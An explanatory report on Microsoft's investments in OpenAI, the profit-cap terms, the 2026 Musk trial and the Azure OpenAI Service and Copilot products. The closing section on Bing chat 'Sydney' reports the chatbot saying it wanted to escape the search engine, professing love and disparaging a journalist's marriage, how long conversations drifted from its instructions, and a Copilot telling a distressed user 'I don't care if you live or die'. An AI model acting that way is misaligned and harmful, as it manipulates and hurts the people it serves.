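# Microsoft's 2021 and 2023 investments in OpenAI and the Azure OpenAI Service

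## What did Microsoft commit in 2021 and 2023, and what did it get in return?

OpenAI is the American AI company behind ChatGPT, and Microsoft was its main backer as it became famous. Microsoft agreed to invest $13 billion in three rounds: $1 billion in July 2019, up to $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. In return, it got a claim on a limited amount of OpenAI's future profit, a licence to its models, and the right to be its exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI would rent its computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

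Much of what the public knows about the terms comes from a lawsuit filed in August 2024 by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He alleged that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned their charitable purpose with Microsoft's help. The case reached a jury in California in spring 2026. The most useful document is FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the undisputed facts. The testimony needs more care because Microsoft was a defendant, and its executives had strong reasons to stress the risks they took and play down the power they gained.

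### OpenAI and the first billion

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. It aimed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and promised to do so for everyone's benefit. Donations funded the lab, but by 2017 the founders doubted that donations could ever be enough.

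Training a large model is expensive because the model learns by adjusting a vast number of internal values, a little at a time, as it processes enormous amounts of data. This takes thousands of specialised chips running for long periods. In 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips to train a system that could play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft executive Jason Zander told chief executive Satya Nadella that the cost made the idea a "non-starter", according to court documents reviewed by GeekWire, a Seattle technology site. OpenAI went to Google instead. Sutskever told the jury nine years later that "if there is no funding, there is no big computer", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

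In March 2019, OpenAI created a capped-profit arm, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit. Investors could earn a return up to a set limit, and whatever the company made beyond those limits would go to the nonprofit. Investors got no vote on how managers ran the business (Fortune, 2025). The draft terms that Altman sent Musk in August 2018 advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to the list of trial exhibits in Techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). After forming OpenAI LP, OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into it, so the nonprofit kept control of the business but very little else.

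Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told colleagues that the cap was larger than the value of 90% of public companies, and doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion with an option on a second billion. The two sides also signed a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement, which contains most of the non-financial terms and which they amended with each later round. Under the first version, Microsoft would build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and be OpenAI's only cloud provider. It also got the exclusive right to commercialise one model for one year, during which OpenAI could not release that model as open source. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it would license some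 of its technology and let Microsoft do most of the selling.

Within six months the companies had their first AI supercomputer, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, the language model that made OpenAI well known among developers. Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020.

### The rounds of 2021 and 2023

By late October 2020 OpenAI was considering more money from Microsoft, and Altman texted Musk for advice about it. In February 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft's negotiators that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as ...". The deal closed in March 2021. GeekWire gives its size as up to $2 billion, while the judge wrote that Microsoft invested $2 billion. Microsoft also promised more supercomputing capacity and received wider rights to commercialise the results.

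Neither company announced the 2021 round. It became public only in January 2023, when both mentioned "previous investments in 2019 and 2021" in their statements about the next one. For almost two years, outsiders trying to judge how dependent OpenAI was on Microsoft knew of only a $1 billion commitment, when the actual commitment was up to three times that.

The size of Microsoft's third investment was under discussion before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Nadella was writing to colleagues about a further $10 billion in April 2022, and GeekWire reports that negotiations began that summer. In October the news site The Information reported that talks were advanced, and Musk sent the article to Altman, complaining that this was "a bait and switch". Altman had also told his staff that year that Microsoft's next investment, of as much as $10 billion, depended on a revenue target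 of $100 million. ChatGPT's success may well have made the deal easier to sign.

On 23 January 2023, Microsoft announced the "third phase" of the partnership, a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment", but gave no figure. OpenAI (2023) was just as vague. The same day, Bass (2023), in the Bloomberg report *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI*, put the total at $10 billion "over multiple years", citing one unnamed person familiar with the talks. The figure was widely repeated for three years despite this thin sourcing, and it was correct. Gonzalez Rogers listed it among the undisputed facts, and Nadella gave the same figure under oath. The money went into OpenAI Global, LLC, a new company that replaced OpenAI LP as the vehicle for investors.

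It is less clear how much of it was cash. Two people told Bass that much of the value would take the form of Azure computing, as with Microsoft's earlier investment, though Fortune (2019) had described the first billion as cash, some of which might return to Microsoft as cloud purchases. The judge recorded only totals, without separating cash from computing or giving a schedule of instalments. The difference probably mattered little to OpenAI, because computing was its main expense and it could buy computing only from Azure, so much of any cash would have gone back to Microsoft anyway.

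The $13 billion also leaves out much of what Microsoft spent. Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at the company, testified that its total spending related to OpenAI would be "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026, GeekWire reported. That total includes Azure infrastructure and hosting costs as well as the investments, which are the smaller part. It isn't the price of the 2023 deal, because it covers spending well beyond that deal and some of the infrastructure brings in revenue.

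### Microsoft's reasons

Nadella was worried about paying for another company's rise. In the April 2022 email, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the early 1980s, IBM built its personal computer around an operating system from Microsoft, then a small supplier. Microsoft kept the right to sell that system to other manufacturers, and within some years it mattered more than IBM.

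On the stand, Nadella called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so its own AI teams went without the chips it gave to OpenAI. "We were outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development," he said, in testimony that GeekWire covered, and he called the result "a massive dependency on OpenAI". That was why he wanted access to the intellectual property. Nadella had an interest in this account, which makes Microsoft look brave and exposed. The email is better evidence because he wrote it four years before the trial and only for colleagues.

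Microsoft's case for relying on OpenAI dated from June 2019, when Hood and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, asked the board to approve the first billion. Scott, who was anxious about Google's lead, wrote that Microsoft had "gaps in experience and talent" that would make a programme of its own slow and risky. He also wanted a customer that would push Azure to its limits and so teach Microsoft what kind of infrastructure to build. Hood expected Microsoft to earn far more from Azure revenue than from any capped return. Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, argued unsuccessfully against the whole idea and wanted Microsoft "to just do our own", according to Nadella's deposition.

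### What each side got

Microsoft received a right to profits, up to caps totaling $92 billion across the three rounds. Its other gains look at least as important.

Microsoft's main return was the licence, which began in 2019 with one model for one year and grew with each amendment. By January 2025, according to Microsoft (2025), it covered OpenAI's intellectual property, including models and infrastructure, for use in Microsoft's own products until 2030. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that Nadella called the licence "exclusive" in court and said that Microsoft also received OpenAI's "know-how". Some of that know-how came through staff, as Microsoft won the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and, in future, one for every ten people OpenAI employs.

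"Exclusive" is best read as meaning that no third company, such as Google or Amazon, could get what Microsoft had, since OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology. Altman told Musk in October 2020 that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3 to use in Microsoft's products, but that "we still get to retain autonomy to release our work ourselves". The 2023 announcement also left each company free to commercialise the technology independently. OpenAI could therefore launch ChatGPT, charge for it and sell access to its models through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another), even where this meant competing with Microsoft.

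Microsoft also earned money when OpenAI sold to its own customers, because serving them required more computing from Azure, the exclusive cloud provider for all of OpenAI's research, products and API. Nadella named payments for Azure as one of three sources of income from the partnership.

OpenAI also remained a capped-profit company under a nonprofit board, and it got computing it could not have paid for with donations. Altman believed in 2020 that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind", Google's AI lab, without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft offered them "with the least compromise".

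### The AGI limit

Microsoft also compromised by accepting rights, from 2019, that covered only what OpenAI called "pre-AGI" technology. If OpenAI's board declared that it had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its claim to later models. The 36-page contract from 2019, which became public at the trial, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This wording, taken almost verbatim from OpenAI's charter, is fine for a mission statement but too vague for a contract because it gives no test for "most" and no way to measure the work. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations at the time because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

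The 2023 agreement seems to have added a harder test for AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a summary of a December 2024 report by The Information. According to that report, the 2023 terms counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in all. If this is accurate, Microsoft had made it very difficult for OpenAI's board to cut it off early.

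But the limit itself stayed in place until 2025. Some press accounts of the 2026 testimony say it ended in 2023, but OpenAI's statement of 28 October 2025 rules that out. Among that month's changes, OpenAI (2025) listed that Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and that this "now includes models post-AGI". The word "now" would make no sense if Microsoft had already held those rights for two years. Nadella's testimony, as Piedmont Exedra reported it, also dates the change to 2025. A further amendment in April 2026 removed what was left of the clause.

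### How much control did this buy?

Nadella testified that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but did not control the company, according to the trade magazine Redmondmag (2026). The formal arrangements gave his claim some support. Microsoft held no seat on OpenAI's board, although Fortune reported in 2019 that it was entitled to one and had not used it. Wetter said in his deposition that Microsoft had "zero voting rights".

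Microsoft did have a veto over OpenAI's major decisions. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 describes approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of a majority of the investors (the limited partners), with votes weighted by the capital each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so no major decision could pass without its consent. At one point its share of the capital reached 98%.

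Wetter testified that Microsoft never rejected a request, but its veto may still have influenced what OpenAI proposed, since people who know that a partner can block a plan usually bring one the partner can accept. When OpenAI wanted to drop its capped-profit structure in 2025, it needed Microsoft's agreement, and Microsoft came out of the negotiation with about 27% of the new company. The veto did not let Microsoft choose OpenAI's chief executive or direct its research.

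On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board fired Altman without consulting Microsoft. Nadella and Scott heard of it from an OpenAI executive 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Microsoft's contracts did not help, but it could offer everyone at OpenAI another job. Over the weekend it prepared a new subsidiary to take in Altman and his staff, which it estimated would cost roughly $25 billion, and hundreds of employees said they would go. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, then voted to bring Altman back because he feared that OpenAI would fall apart. While Altman negotiated his return, he asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, formerly of Google, and Bing Gordon, formerly of Amazon's board, because of their ties to competitors, and neither got a seat. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had sought his opinion and that the board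 was free to ignore it, which it sometimes did. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought the economist Larry Summers "too risky", but Summers joined the board anyway.

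## How were OpenAI's profits to be divided, and what has Microsoft received?

The profit terms leaked before the companies announced the 2023 deal. Prospective investors had received documents about the deal in the preceding weeks, and by 9 January journalists knew roughly how OpenAI would divide any money it made. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) gives the fullest account, drawing on documents that Fortune had seen.

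OpenAI's first investors would recover their capital before anyone else got anything. Microsoft would then take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had its $13 billion back. After that, Microsoft would take 49% until it reached a cap of $92 billion, and other investors and OpenAI's employees would take another 49%, up to a cap of about $150 billion. That left 2% for the nonprofit, according to Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023). As the investors reached their caps, their shares would also pass to the nonprofit, so if OpenAI made enough money, the nonprofit would eventually receive all of its profits. Kahn wrote that "OpenAI is lending the company to Microsoft" for a period that depended on how fast OpenAI could make money.

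Microsoft had a temporary claim on 49% of OpenAI's profits, during one stage of repayment. It had no ordinary shareholder's vote, though it could block major decisions. People often described this as owning 49% of OpenAI, and Semafor itself wrote of "a 49% stake", but an owner of 49% of an ordinary company has a permanent claim on 49% of its value and usually 49% of the votes.

### How much profit would it take?

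To recover $13 billion from 75% of the profits, Microsoft needed OpenAI to earn 13 ÷ 0.75, or about $17.3 billion. Microsoft would then be $79 billion short of its cap. Collecting that from 49% of the profits would take another 79 ÷ 0.49, or about $161 billion, in profit. In total, OpenAI had to earn roughly $179 billion before Microsoft's claim ended, on top of whatever the first investors took at the start. The nonprofit's 2% would have come to about $3.2 billion over the 49% stage.

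This assumes that the $92 billion includes the original $13 billion. Kahn wrote that Microsoft would keep its 49% until it "earns a profit of $92 billion", which could mean $92 billion on top of the $13 billion. The total would then be about $205 billion. The first reading is more likely, because two weeks earlier Fortune had described $92 billion as the most Microsoft could make from its whole investment, and it is also an overall figure in the evidence at the 2026 trial.

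OpenAI was far from making profits on this scale. For 2022 it projected revenue of just under $30 million, costs of $544.5 million and a loss of more than $508 million. (Kahn gives $544.5 million as the net loss, but it is the sum of the costs he lists.) It hoped for $1 billion in revenue in 2024. If all of that were profit, and OpenAI made the same profit every year, Microsoft would take 179 years to reach its cap.

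### A cap that grew

Each investor's cap, called its target redemption amount in the contracts, was the total it could receive from OpenAI before its claim ended. At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyers showed a January 2023 memo from Microsoft's management to its board that put Microsoft's target at $92 billion, confirming the leaked figure. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) also reported this target.

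According to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, the target described in the memo would also rise with inflation and by an additional 20% a year from 2025 until Microsoft had received it in full. The early reports had missed this provision. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, told the court that the increases would more than double the $92 billion in less than four years. Four increases of 20% would bring it to about $191 billion, before any inflation adjustment. OpenAI would then have had to earn about $380 billion, rather than $179 billion, for Microsoft to receive the full amount.

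The increases could also exceed the repayments. The first increase alone would add $18.4 billion to what OpenAI owed. While Microsoft was taking 75% of profits, OpenAI would need to earn about $24.5 billion a year to keep the balance from growing, and at 49% it would need almost $38 billion. If profits came late, as expected, a cap that grew by a fifth every year would do little to limit Microsoft's return.

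The increase was reasonable enough from Microsoft's point of view. The original target was about seven times its investment, which is an excellent return after five years and a fairly ordinary one after thirty. But the increase weakens the claim that OpenAI's structure reserved the largest gains for the public. The nonprofit was last to be paid, and after 2025 the amount that others could receive before it would grow every year in which OpenAI failed to make very large profits.

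### What was left for the nonprofit?

According to Luciano-Adams, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay every investor its target. The nonprofit's own target was $6.08 billion, or 2.22% of that total, in return for intellectual property that the agreement valued at $60.8 million. Microsoft's target was about 15 times as large. "Is Microsoft's contribution really [15 times] more important?" Schizer asked. If so, he suggested, perhaps they should have done it without the nonprofit.

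The 2.22% doesn't include the residual, everything OpenAI earned after paying all the targets, which would go to the nonprofit. Schizer knew this, and objected that the 20% increases would reduce it. His comparison also depends heavily on how one values the nonprofit's contribution. The nonprofit's target was 100 times its stated investment, while Microsoft's was only about seven times. The nonprofit still got so little in dollars because the agreement valued its contribution at only $60.8 million. That looks low for research that persuaded Microsoft to commit $13 billion, although much of that research would have been worth very little without Microsoft's computers.

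Nadella answered that Microsoft might have lost everything. When Molo said "Not bad" about the $92 billion, Nadella told him to write down "zero" or "negative" as possible outcomes too. The argument is persuasive for 2019, when OpenAI had no product and few other backers. It is weaker for 2023, because $10 billion of the $13 billion came after ChatGPT had attracted a million users in five days. Semafor's reporter wrote at the time that the investment "isn't much of a gamble", since OpenAI would spend most of the money on Microsoft's cloud.

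OpenAI and Microsoft also pointed to the current value of the nonprofit's stake. By the time of the trial the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the business. OpenAI's representatives testified that this stake was worth nearly $200 billion, which is more than 30 times the target Schizer complained about. However, the Foundation got the stake in a 2025 renegotiation, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved, and gave up its claim to the residual in exchange. The stake's value is therefore weak evidence of whether the 2023 terms were fair. Luciano-Adams noted that the Foundation had made few grants and until recently had no full-time staff. Marc Toberoff, another of Musk's lawyers, objected that it had no expertise in AI safety or governance. Nadella, who had praised the Foundation's wealth, admitted that he knew little about what it did.

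### Musk's claim against Microsoft

Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. His only claim against Microsoft was that it had aided and abetted the breach of trust, GeekWire reported. According to Fortune (2026), he asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages, which would go to a charitable trust. OpenAI and Microsoft might both have had to pay.

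Musk lost on 18 May 2026. After deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that he had sued OpenAI and its founders too late. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they never reached the question about Microsoft, because the claim that it had aided a breach depended on the claim Musk had brought too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". The court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

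The American Bazaar reported that the limitation dates ranged from 5 August 2021 to 5 August 2022, depending on the claim, which puts them all between Microsoft's second and third investments. The jury therefore accepted that the harm Musk alleged had happened before the $10 billion deal, and nobody ruled on whether that deal had shortchanged the nonprofit. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

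### Revenue share and the new terms

Microsoft probably never received any money under the profit stages, because OpenAI was still losing money when the two companies abolished the stages in October 2025. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* estimated OpenAI's loss for the three months to September 2025 from the $3.1 billion that Microsoft had charged against its own income. The $11.5 billion figure is rough. It matches Microsoft's charge divided by a 27% stake, but Microsoft bases the charge on what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at book value. Still, with a charge that large, OpenAI almost certainly had no profit to share.

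OpenAI also owed Microsoft a revenue share, which is a percentage of sales due whether or not the company makes a profit. Because OpenAI's sales and losses were both growing fast, Microsoft received nothing from the profit share but growing payments from the revenue share. Microsoft also paid OpenAI a revenue share until April 2026. The companies' announcements don't give either percentage.

The 2025 recapitalisation replaced the profit stages with shares. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and Microsoft received about 27% of it. OpenAI valued this stake at about $135 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft gave up its right to 75% of the first profits. In return, its shares have no cap on their value and don't pass to the nonprofit after Microsoft has earned a set amount.

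Microsoft's shares were already worth an estimated $135 billion, more than its original $92 billion target. But the target was for cash that OpenAI might pay over decades, whereas Microsoft would have to sell the shares to get the $135 billion.

Under the October agreement, OpenAI also promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, which had let it take on new work before OpenAI could give it to another provider. The revenue share would continue until a panel of experts verified that OpenAI had achieved AGI, but the payments would be spread over a longer period than before.

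The companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. Under the amendment announced by OpenAI (2026), Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI still pays Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a fixed total. OpenAI didn't publish that total, but The Information reported that it was $38 billion.

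The payments to Microsoft no longer depend on whether anyone declares AGI, and OpenAI knows the most it will have to pay. If The Information's figure is right, the revenue share alone could still return almost three times what Microsoft agreed to invest.

| | 2023 terms | After October 2025 | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's claim on OpenAI | 75%, then 49% of profits, up to a cap | About 27% of the shares | Shares, about 25% by June 2026 |
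| Revenue share from OpenAI | A percentage of sales | Continues until experts verify AGI | Continues through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Cloud | Azure only | Azure for the API, others for some products | Any provider, normally Azure first |

### What Microsoft has booked

By the end of June 2026, more than three years after the last round, Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, according to its annual report. Its stake had fallen to about 25%, partly because OpenAI had raised money from other investors.

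Microsoft recorded net losses on OpenAI of $1.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025, then a net gain of $6.5 billion in fiscal 2026, for a total gain of about $0.2 billion over the three years. Most of the 2026 gain came from the recapitalisation, which changed the book value of Microsoft's holding without bringing in cash. The book value is also far below what the shares might fetch. In June 2026 Microsoft carried OpenAI and all the other investments it accounts for in the same way at a combined $12 billion. A quarter of OpenAI would have been worth about $213 billion at the $852 billion valuation that Luciano-Adams gave in May.

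Microsoft booked $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in fiscal 2026, including the revenue share. OpenAI owed it $6 billion at the end of June 2026. In the following quarter, to September, Microsoft booked $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its total revenue, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. That was more than its revenue from Xbox, or from search and advertising. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis of Microsoft's filings which found that OpenAI accounted for around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue.

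The $24.1 billion a year from OpenAI is revenue, not profit, so it doesn't show that Microsoft has made back its $13 billion investment. Most of it is probably rent for computers, and Microsoft has to buy the chips, put up the buildings and pay for the electricity before OpenAI can use them. Across the whole company, Microsoft's depreciation expense (the yearly cost of equipment and buildings wearing out) rose from $22 billion to $34.3 billion in fiscal 2026. A cloud provider that had never invested in OpenAI could earn the same kind of revenue by renting it computers.

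Microsoft doesn't have to supply computing power in exchange for its revenue share, so this is the part of the $24.1 billion that most resembles a return on the investment. Microsoft doesn't report it separately. Some of the rest is Microsoft's own money coming back, because OpenAI spent much of the investment on Azure. But one year's sales to OpenAI were about twice everything Microsoft had ever paid into the company, so most of the recent revenue must have come from OpenAI's customers and its other investors.

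The investment helped Microsoft win this business because it came with the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. Hood predicted in 2019 that Azure revenue would be worth far more to Microsoft than any capped return, and she was right about the revenue. Microsoft does not disclose in its accounts how much of that revenue it keeps after paying for the data centres.

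## How did OpenAI's models reach customers through Azure and Microsoft's products?

Microsoft's licence let it sell access to OpenAI's models through the Azure OpenAI Service, for businesses that wanted to build their own software, and put the models into its own products, such as Bing and Word. The two routes overlapped a good deal. When Microsoft opened the service to more customers in January 2023, it described the service as the same production service that ran GitHub Copilot, Power BI and Designer.

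### Buying OpenAI's models from Microsoft

A business can buy the same models from OpenAI or Microsoft, though the services around them differ. Microsoft says the two companies develop their APIs together so that customers can move between them fairly easily.

When a business buys from OpenAI, OpenAI runs the model, sets the terms, receives the data and sends the bill. On Azure, Microsoft runs the model on its own computers, under the customer's ordinary Azure contract plus some extra terms for AI. Microsoft promises that OpenAI can't see what customers send or what the model answers, and that nobody will train general-purpose models on this material without the customer's permission. The models on Azure don't exchange anything with ChatGPT or OpenAI's own API. Microsoft also promised customers of its Copilot products that OpenAI can't see their prompts or the answers (Microsoft, 2024).

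Microsoft also collects customers' payments. Until April 2026, each company paid the other a share of revenue, so they had less reason than most rivals to compete for a customer.

The privacy promise was a large part of what Microsoft was selling. A bank that already keeps its records on Azure has checked Microsoft's security and signed its contracts, and may not want to repeat that with a young AI company. But if OpenAI can't see how Azure customers use its models, it can't catch misuse either, and has to rely on Microsoft to do it.

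### From invitation to general release

Microsoft announced the Azure OpenAI Service on 2 November 2021, at its Ignite conference. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 through its own API since 2020, but some potential customers wanted private networks, tighter access controls or more capacity. Microsoft offered access by invitation to customers with "well-defined use cases", according to its *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI for Azure, explained that the models had learned from internet text containing vulgar language, racial stereotypes and personal information. Microsoft wanted to see how its safeguards worked with a few customers first.

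Microsoft made the Azure OpenAI Service generally available on 16 January 2023, a week before the companies announced the $10 billion round. Fortune noted that only a limited number of customers had been able to use the service until then. Even after the release, businesses had to apply and describe what they planned to build. Customers could now use GPT-3.5, the code-writing model Codex and the image generator DALL-E 2. Moveworks, which makes software for company help desks, used the service to find gaps in its customers' help articles and draft new ones.

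ChatGPT followed on 9 March as a preview. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *ChatGPT in Preview on Azure OpenAI Service* (2023), Microsoft at first offered it only to "managed" customers and partners, meaning those with a Microsoft account team. It cost $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, or about a dollar for 375,000 English words, since a token is a fragment of text averaging about three quarters of a word. Microsoft said the whole service had more than 1,000 customers at that point. One of them, the American office-supplies company ODP Corporation, was building a chatbot for its personnel department to review documents and write job descriptions.

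Microsoft added GPT-4 to the Azure OpenAI Service on 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released it (Microsoft, *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service*, 2023). Existing customers had to apply separately for access.

### What happens to a request

The service, now called Azure OpenAI in Foundry Models, is part of Microsoft Foundry, a larger Azure product through which Microsoft also sells models from other developers. Customers can use the service to generate text and images, customise a model by training it on their own examples, or submit large batches of work to run when there is spare capacity.

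A customer first chooses a model and deploys it, which sets up a private connection for the customer's own programs. The customer also decides where Microsoft may process the data. A standard deployment keeps processing within a geography the customer picks. A "DataZone" deployment allows processing anywhere within a wider area, such as the United States or the European Union, and a "Global" deployment allows it wherever Microsoft runs the model.

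An insurer, for example, might build a tool that answers employees' questions about its policies. The tool sends each question to Azure as a prompt. If the insurer has connected its own documents, the service finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Separate AI models, which Microsoft used to call content filters and now calls guardrails, check the prompt for harmful material. The main model then writes an answer, which the guardrails also check before the tool shows it to the employee. The main model does not retain the exchange, but some optional features store the conversation until the customer deletes it.

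Microsoft also watches for customers who misuse the service repeatedly, which a check on single messages could miss. Its software looks for suspicious patterns and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers for review. Another AI model usually reviews the sample, but Microsoft employees sometimes read it too. They can open only what the system has flagged or what belongs to a suspicious pattern, and a manager must approve their access. For deployments in the European Economic Area, the human reviewers are also located there. If Microsoft finds serious or recurring abuse, it can slow down or suspend the account.

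Microsoft's staff can still read customers' data, despite the promise that OpenAI can't. Customers who don't want this, such as some who handle medical or legal records, can apply to switch off human review. Microsoft warns that doing so may make abuse detection less accurate.

Microsoft no longer states on its privacy page how long it keeps flagged text. As late as September 2024, it stated there that it stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Simon (2025) pointed out in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, that the company had removed that sentence. Microsoft now states that automated review involves no storage, but that it does store material for human review.

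### Looser rules on who may use it

In July 2024, eighteen months after its general release, the Azure OpenAI Service was still open only to approved businesses and partners. They had to register, declare every way they planned to use the models, and file another form before adding a new use. Microsoft could reject any applicant at its "sole discretion", according to its *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*.

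By June 2026, Microsoft had dropped most of these restrictions and let any Azure customer use most models without registering, for any purpose that its terms and code of conduct permit. Customers still need approval for certain restricted models. They can adjust how strict the guardrails are, but they need permission to turn them partly or fully off, or to change the abuse monitoring. Only customers with an account team or in an eligible programme can request that permission.

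Microsoft vetted customers most carefully when the models were weakest. It probably relaxed this vetting because the process was slow, Microsoft wanted to sell the service, and vetting achieved little once anyone could get a similar model elsewhere in a few minutes. Microsoft now relies mainly on catching misuse as it happens, so the guardrails and monitoring matter more than they did in 2021.

### Into Microsoft's own products

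Microsoft's first product feature based on GPT-3 was a tool in Power Apps, its software for building simple business apps without programming. Microsoft added the tool in May 2021, according to WinBuzzer (2021). Users described in ordinary English what the app should do with some data, and the model turned the description into a formula.

GitHub Copilot came a month later and mattered much more. GitHub is a Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code. Copilot suggested the next lines of code while a programmer typed. It ran on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that could translate ordinary language into code. It began as a limited technical preview in June 2021 (Virtualization Review, 2021) and went on general sale a year later at $10 a month. Programming suited these early models because a programmer can run a suggestion and see whether it works.

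Microsoft then added the models to more of its products. Power BI, its tool for analysing business data, got a feature that wrote formulas. Designer, announced in late 2022, made graphics from a written description. By March 2023, Teams Premium was summarising meetings and dividing recordings into chapters, and Viva Sales was suggesting emails to send to customers.

Microsoft 365 Copilot was the most ambitious of these products. Microsoft announced it in March 2023 and began selling it to large businesses that November, at $30 per user per month on top of their existing subscriptions. It works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, where it drafts documents, analyses spreadsheets and summarises long email threads. Before the model answers, the software finds relevant files and messages that the user has permission to see and adds them to the prompt. Windows got its own Copilot in September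 2023, a panel at the side of the screen that could answer questions and change some settings. Microsoft soon gave the Copilot name to Bing chat too.

### Bing chat and "Sydney"

Bing chat made most people notice what Microsoft was doing with OpenAI's models. Microsoft launched it on 7 February 2023 for a limited group of users. It ran on GPT-4, more than a month before OpenAI released that model under its own name. When someone asked a question, Bing searched the web, and the model wrote an answer with links to its sources.

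Within days, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours and came away "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened", according to Mollman (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot had told him that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, and that it loved him and he was not happily married. Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot.

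Microsoft's main remedy was to keep conversations short. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported a limit of five turns, after which the user had to start again. This was crude but sensible, because a chatbot produces each reply by continuing the whole conversation so far. As a conversation grows, any strange exchanges remain part of the text the model works from, and Microsoft's original instructions make up less and less of it. In a paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit later that year, Microsoft called the problem "conversational drift" and listed its other safeguards, including filters on the answers and hidden instructions to guide the model.

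Microsoft kept the chatbot available and gradually allowed longer conversations again. On 22 February it was already bringing Bing chat to phones, according to Fortune's *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023).

Microsoft had tested Bing chat quite heavily, but it had also received warnings. In the summit paper, it described several rounds of red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and tests by people using the chatbot normally. In November 2022, a user in India complained of hostile replies from Sydney, which Microsoft confirmed to Fortune was a precursor of the new Bing. OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft before the launch as well. Jacob Roach, of the technology site Digital Trends, concluded that the warnings "held water". The user's complaint is the more damaging warning because it described the same kind of behaviour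 about three months before Roose's conversation.

The fixes didn't end the problem either. In February 2024, a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot not to use emojis because they would cause extreme pain. Copilot used them repeatedly and then wrote, "I don't care if you live or die", according to Fortune (2024). Microsoft investigated and alleged that people had deliberately tried to provoke harmful replies. That may explain some cases, but a product for the general public has to handle such attempts.

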